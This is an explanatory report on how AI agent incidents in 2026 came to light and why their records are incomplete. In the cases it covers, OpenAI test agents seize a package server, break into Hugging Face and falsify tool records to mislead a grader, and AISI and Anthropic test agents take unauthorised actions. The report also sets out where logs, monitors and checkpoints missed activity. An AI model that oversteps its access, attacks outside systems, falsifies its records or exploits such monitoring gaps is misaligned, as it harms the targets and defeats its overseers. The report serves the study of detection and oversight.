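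Heavy use by the agents took the server down, and on 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the server and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know at the time about the message board or its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

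The audit succeeded on 27 June by the measure used earlier, but the agents carried on because the people who noticed the activity misjudged how serious it was. A high detection probability is of limited use if nobody acts on the findings.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face shut them out on the 13th and disclosed an attack on the 16th. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

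Another alert, on 19 July, concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's network. While investigating it, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service, and it warned Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI therefore learned of its role by comparing its evidence with Hugging Face's, nine days after the first commands ran.

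OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident closely. The 27 June alert also came two weeks before the break-in but did not prevent it.

### How much of the activity did the transcripts cover?

OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they recovered in six days at OpenAI's premises. Their main sources were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's reasoning and tool calls.

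The researchers had to ask OpenAI for data because they couldn't search its systems themselves. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much these covered, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the transcripts for only three of those.

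OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the fifteen messages to their authors. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. The researchers could tell that much of the record was missing only because they had a second record to compare it with. On their own, those 285 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, could easily have seemed nearly complete.

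For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts that it found with a simple search for the message board's name. The researchers already had some of them. They sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 of them to the exact actions that wrote them. They probably identified the agent behind six more and found no author for the last one. They concluded that the agents in their data wrote well over 95% of the board's messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity there. Because the 93% figure comes from a sample of 100, the true figure could be anywhere from about 86% to 97% through chance alone.

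This is the comparison between overlapping records described earlier, made in only one direction, and it has the same weakness. The sample came from the message board, and OpenAI chose most of the transcripts because they mentioned that board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both the sample and the transcripts.

The "bit over 90%" applies only to activity on one message board. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the package server. The researchers found that estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. Some agents exchanged files through outside services instead, and the researchers can't give a similar figure for everything the agents did.

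Earlier events are even harder to check. The researchers saw one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July, and no board messages from the ten days before the replacement. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps from that period.

### When the transcript stops before the agent

Many transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity. One cause was that the *container*, the isolated environment where an agent ran its commands, sometimes went back to an earlier state. This removed the latest part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent later found messages of its own that it didn't remember sending, so it could have honestly denied sending them if an auditor had asked.

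The researchers estimate that resets removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board. They first calculated 7.5% but considered that too high, for reasons that OpenAI redacted from the published report. Outsiders therefore can't check the correction, although the lower figure is consistent with the message sample.

Other transcripts seem to end too early. The researchers found messages written between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the apparent author's transcript had stopped. The last message came from a program that the agent had left running, so either the transcript was incomplete or the program kept running after the agent stopped. Without that message, an auditor would have had no reason to suspect that anything happened in those hours.

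Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped posting, including the attack's most important coordinators. The researchers think an outside process probably ended the runs, because so many stopped at once, but they don't know what it was. A graph of the agents' messages could make it look as if they had lost interest.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, only approximate start and end times. The researchers found moments when an agent happened to see the real time and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test this, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. OpenAI also retrieved the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes.

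The tests mostly covered stretches where known times were close together. Elsewhere the errors could be much larger, and the worst prediction was about nine hours off. An error of that size is small enough for a day-by-day history of the attack, but a claim that an agent did nothing between midnight and 01:00 could be wrong because an action was assigned the wrong time.

### Were the logs affected?

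The agents wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts to check that they had solved their tasks in the permitted way, so many tried to change what the transcripts would show. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool records in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, where the recorded command or result differed from what had happened on the machine.

All the falsified records investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but they can't rule it out, since successful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. They think agents would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind before getting that good at it.

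The count of 96 falsified records is a minimum because the search that produced it missed some known examples, including one by the agent that had started the message board. An earlier search for deception had not picked up the falsified records, and the researchers learned of them only on their third visit.

OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, saying that none of the manipulation attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Whether the 96 transcripts disprove this depends on which logs OpenAI means.

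According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not use a model to check how agents had solved their tasks, so a falsified transcript could not have misled such a check. If the monitors read the same transcripts as the researchers, some of what they read was false and OpenAI's statement is wrong. The statement may be right if they read a separate log, but OpenAI's report doesn't specify which log they read, and checking that report was outside the scope of the researchers' work. Either way, the 96 transcripts show that the agents altered some of the records that investigators later relied on.

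The two accounts agree more closely on changes to existing entries. Many agents wanted to remove records of their past actions from their transcripts, and the researchers found no case where one succeeded by 13 July.

The evidence from the message board is a little less certain. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the server on 13 and 19 July. The researchers saw agents try and fail to delete or edit messages, and they think it unlikely that the agents changed the copy in any important way. They had no transcripts from after 13 July to confirm this. A daily checkpoint stored outside the agents' reach would have shown whether any message had disappeared from one day to the next.

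The records still have some value. An agent's transcript and the message board came from different components, and they matched for 93 of the 100 sampled messages. But this comparison can check only actions that left a message. It wouldn't expose a false command in a transcript if nothing about the real command reached the board. An operating-system recorder outside the agents' control might have caught the real command.

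### An investigation carried out by a suspect

The researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, with about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The other 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had shut down, so the investigators could not question it.

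The analysis agents made mistakes that took the researchers some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when drawing an early graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

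The researchers did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. This uncertainty matters most for their negative findings, which are as hard to verify as an agent's own denials. For example, the researchers found only weak signs that agents had tried to hide from people, but warn that their searches could have missed a few much stronger cases.

### How long the other cases took

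The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. The agents had internet access, and some safety filters were off. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), dates the activity to 25 to 28 July. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

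AISI's first clue was "unusual data transfers" leaving its systems on 28 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. It then found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

Cyber Daily, a news site, reports that AISI launched an investigation within an hour of discovering the unusual activity. The agents' first action may have come up to three days before that discovery, so the often-quoted hour doesn't measure how long AISI took to contain them. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, adds that AISI ended the tests after detecting the activity.

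Two other cases have longer delays, measured to disclosure rather than detection. The online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June, and the Australian government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its own models during tests dating back to April. If the first intrusion was in April, the public heard about it three to four months later. In both cases, somebody must have known earlier, so the time to detection was probably shorter.

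| Case | When it happened | How it came to light | Delay | What these records or dates leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take control of OpenAI's package server | 26 June | Responders investigate after the server goes down, 5 July | 9 days | Most of what the agents wrote before 6 July |
| Hugging Face break-in, seen by Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out, 13 July | About 2 days at most | Any part played by agents that never used the message board |
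| Hugging Face break-in, seen by OpenAI | 11–13 July | Credentials match Hugging Face's, 20 July | 9 days | Whether any subtle falsification escaped notice |
| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | Unusual outgoing traffic, 28 July | Up to 3 days | Whether AISI found every such action |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Government hears of it, 10 September | 84 days | When somebody first noticed |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic's disclosure, 30 July | 3 to 4 months | When Anthropic first noticed |

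Where the first clue is known, it came from something other than the agents' own reports. The agents at OpenAI had many chances to speak up, but a search of all the transcripts found only three to six examples of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents did.

### Why known incidents give no miss rate

These are all actions that somebody found. Suppose four incidents are known. If people discover 80% of such incidents, there would be about five in total, with one still unknown. If people discover only 10%, there would be about 40, with 36 unknown. The four known incidents are the same in either case, so nobody can tell from them which rate is closer to the truth.

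AISI's case does include the total number of runs. Its investigators found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122, or about 8%. The conditions were deliberately permissive, and even for those runs the true share could be higher, because investigators may have missed some actions. To estimate how many they missed, AISI would need planted actions or a second record.

The recorded delays are also biased toward short ones, because an incident can't enter the table until somebody discovers it. In early October 2026, the longest observable delay for an action on 18 June was about 16 weeks. If a similar action from that day takes a year to discover, it won't raise the average until June 2027.

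Large and clumsy actions are also more likely to be discovered. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and earlier activity of the same kind had overloaded a server. AISI noticed its agents because of the data they sent out. An agent that sent one short email from a law firm would have produced neither sign, and the recipient might have had no reason to report it.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident also seem to have made little effort to hide from people. They tried to change the transcripts to influence an automated grader, and they discussed this openly in their reasoning, apparently without expecting the grader to read it. Much of what investigators know about the falsified records comes from that reasoning and from messages the agents left for each other. Agents trying to deceive investigators would have had good reason to write down much less.
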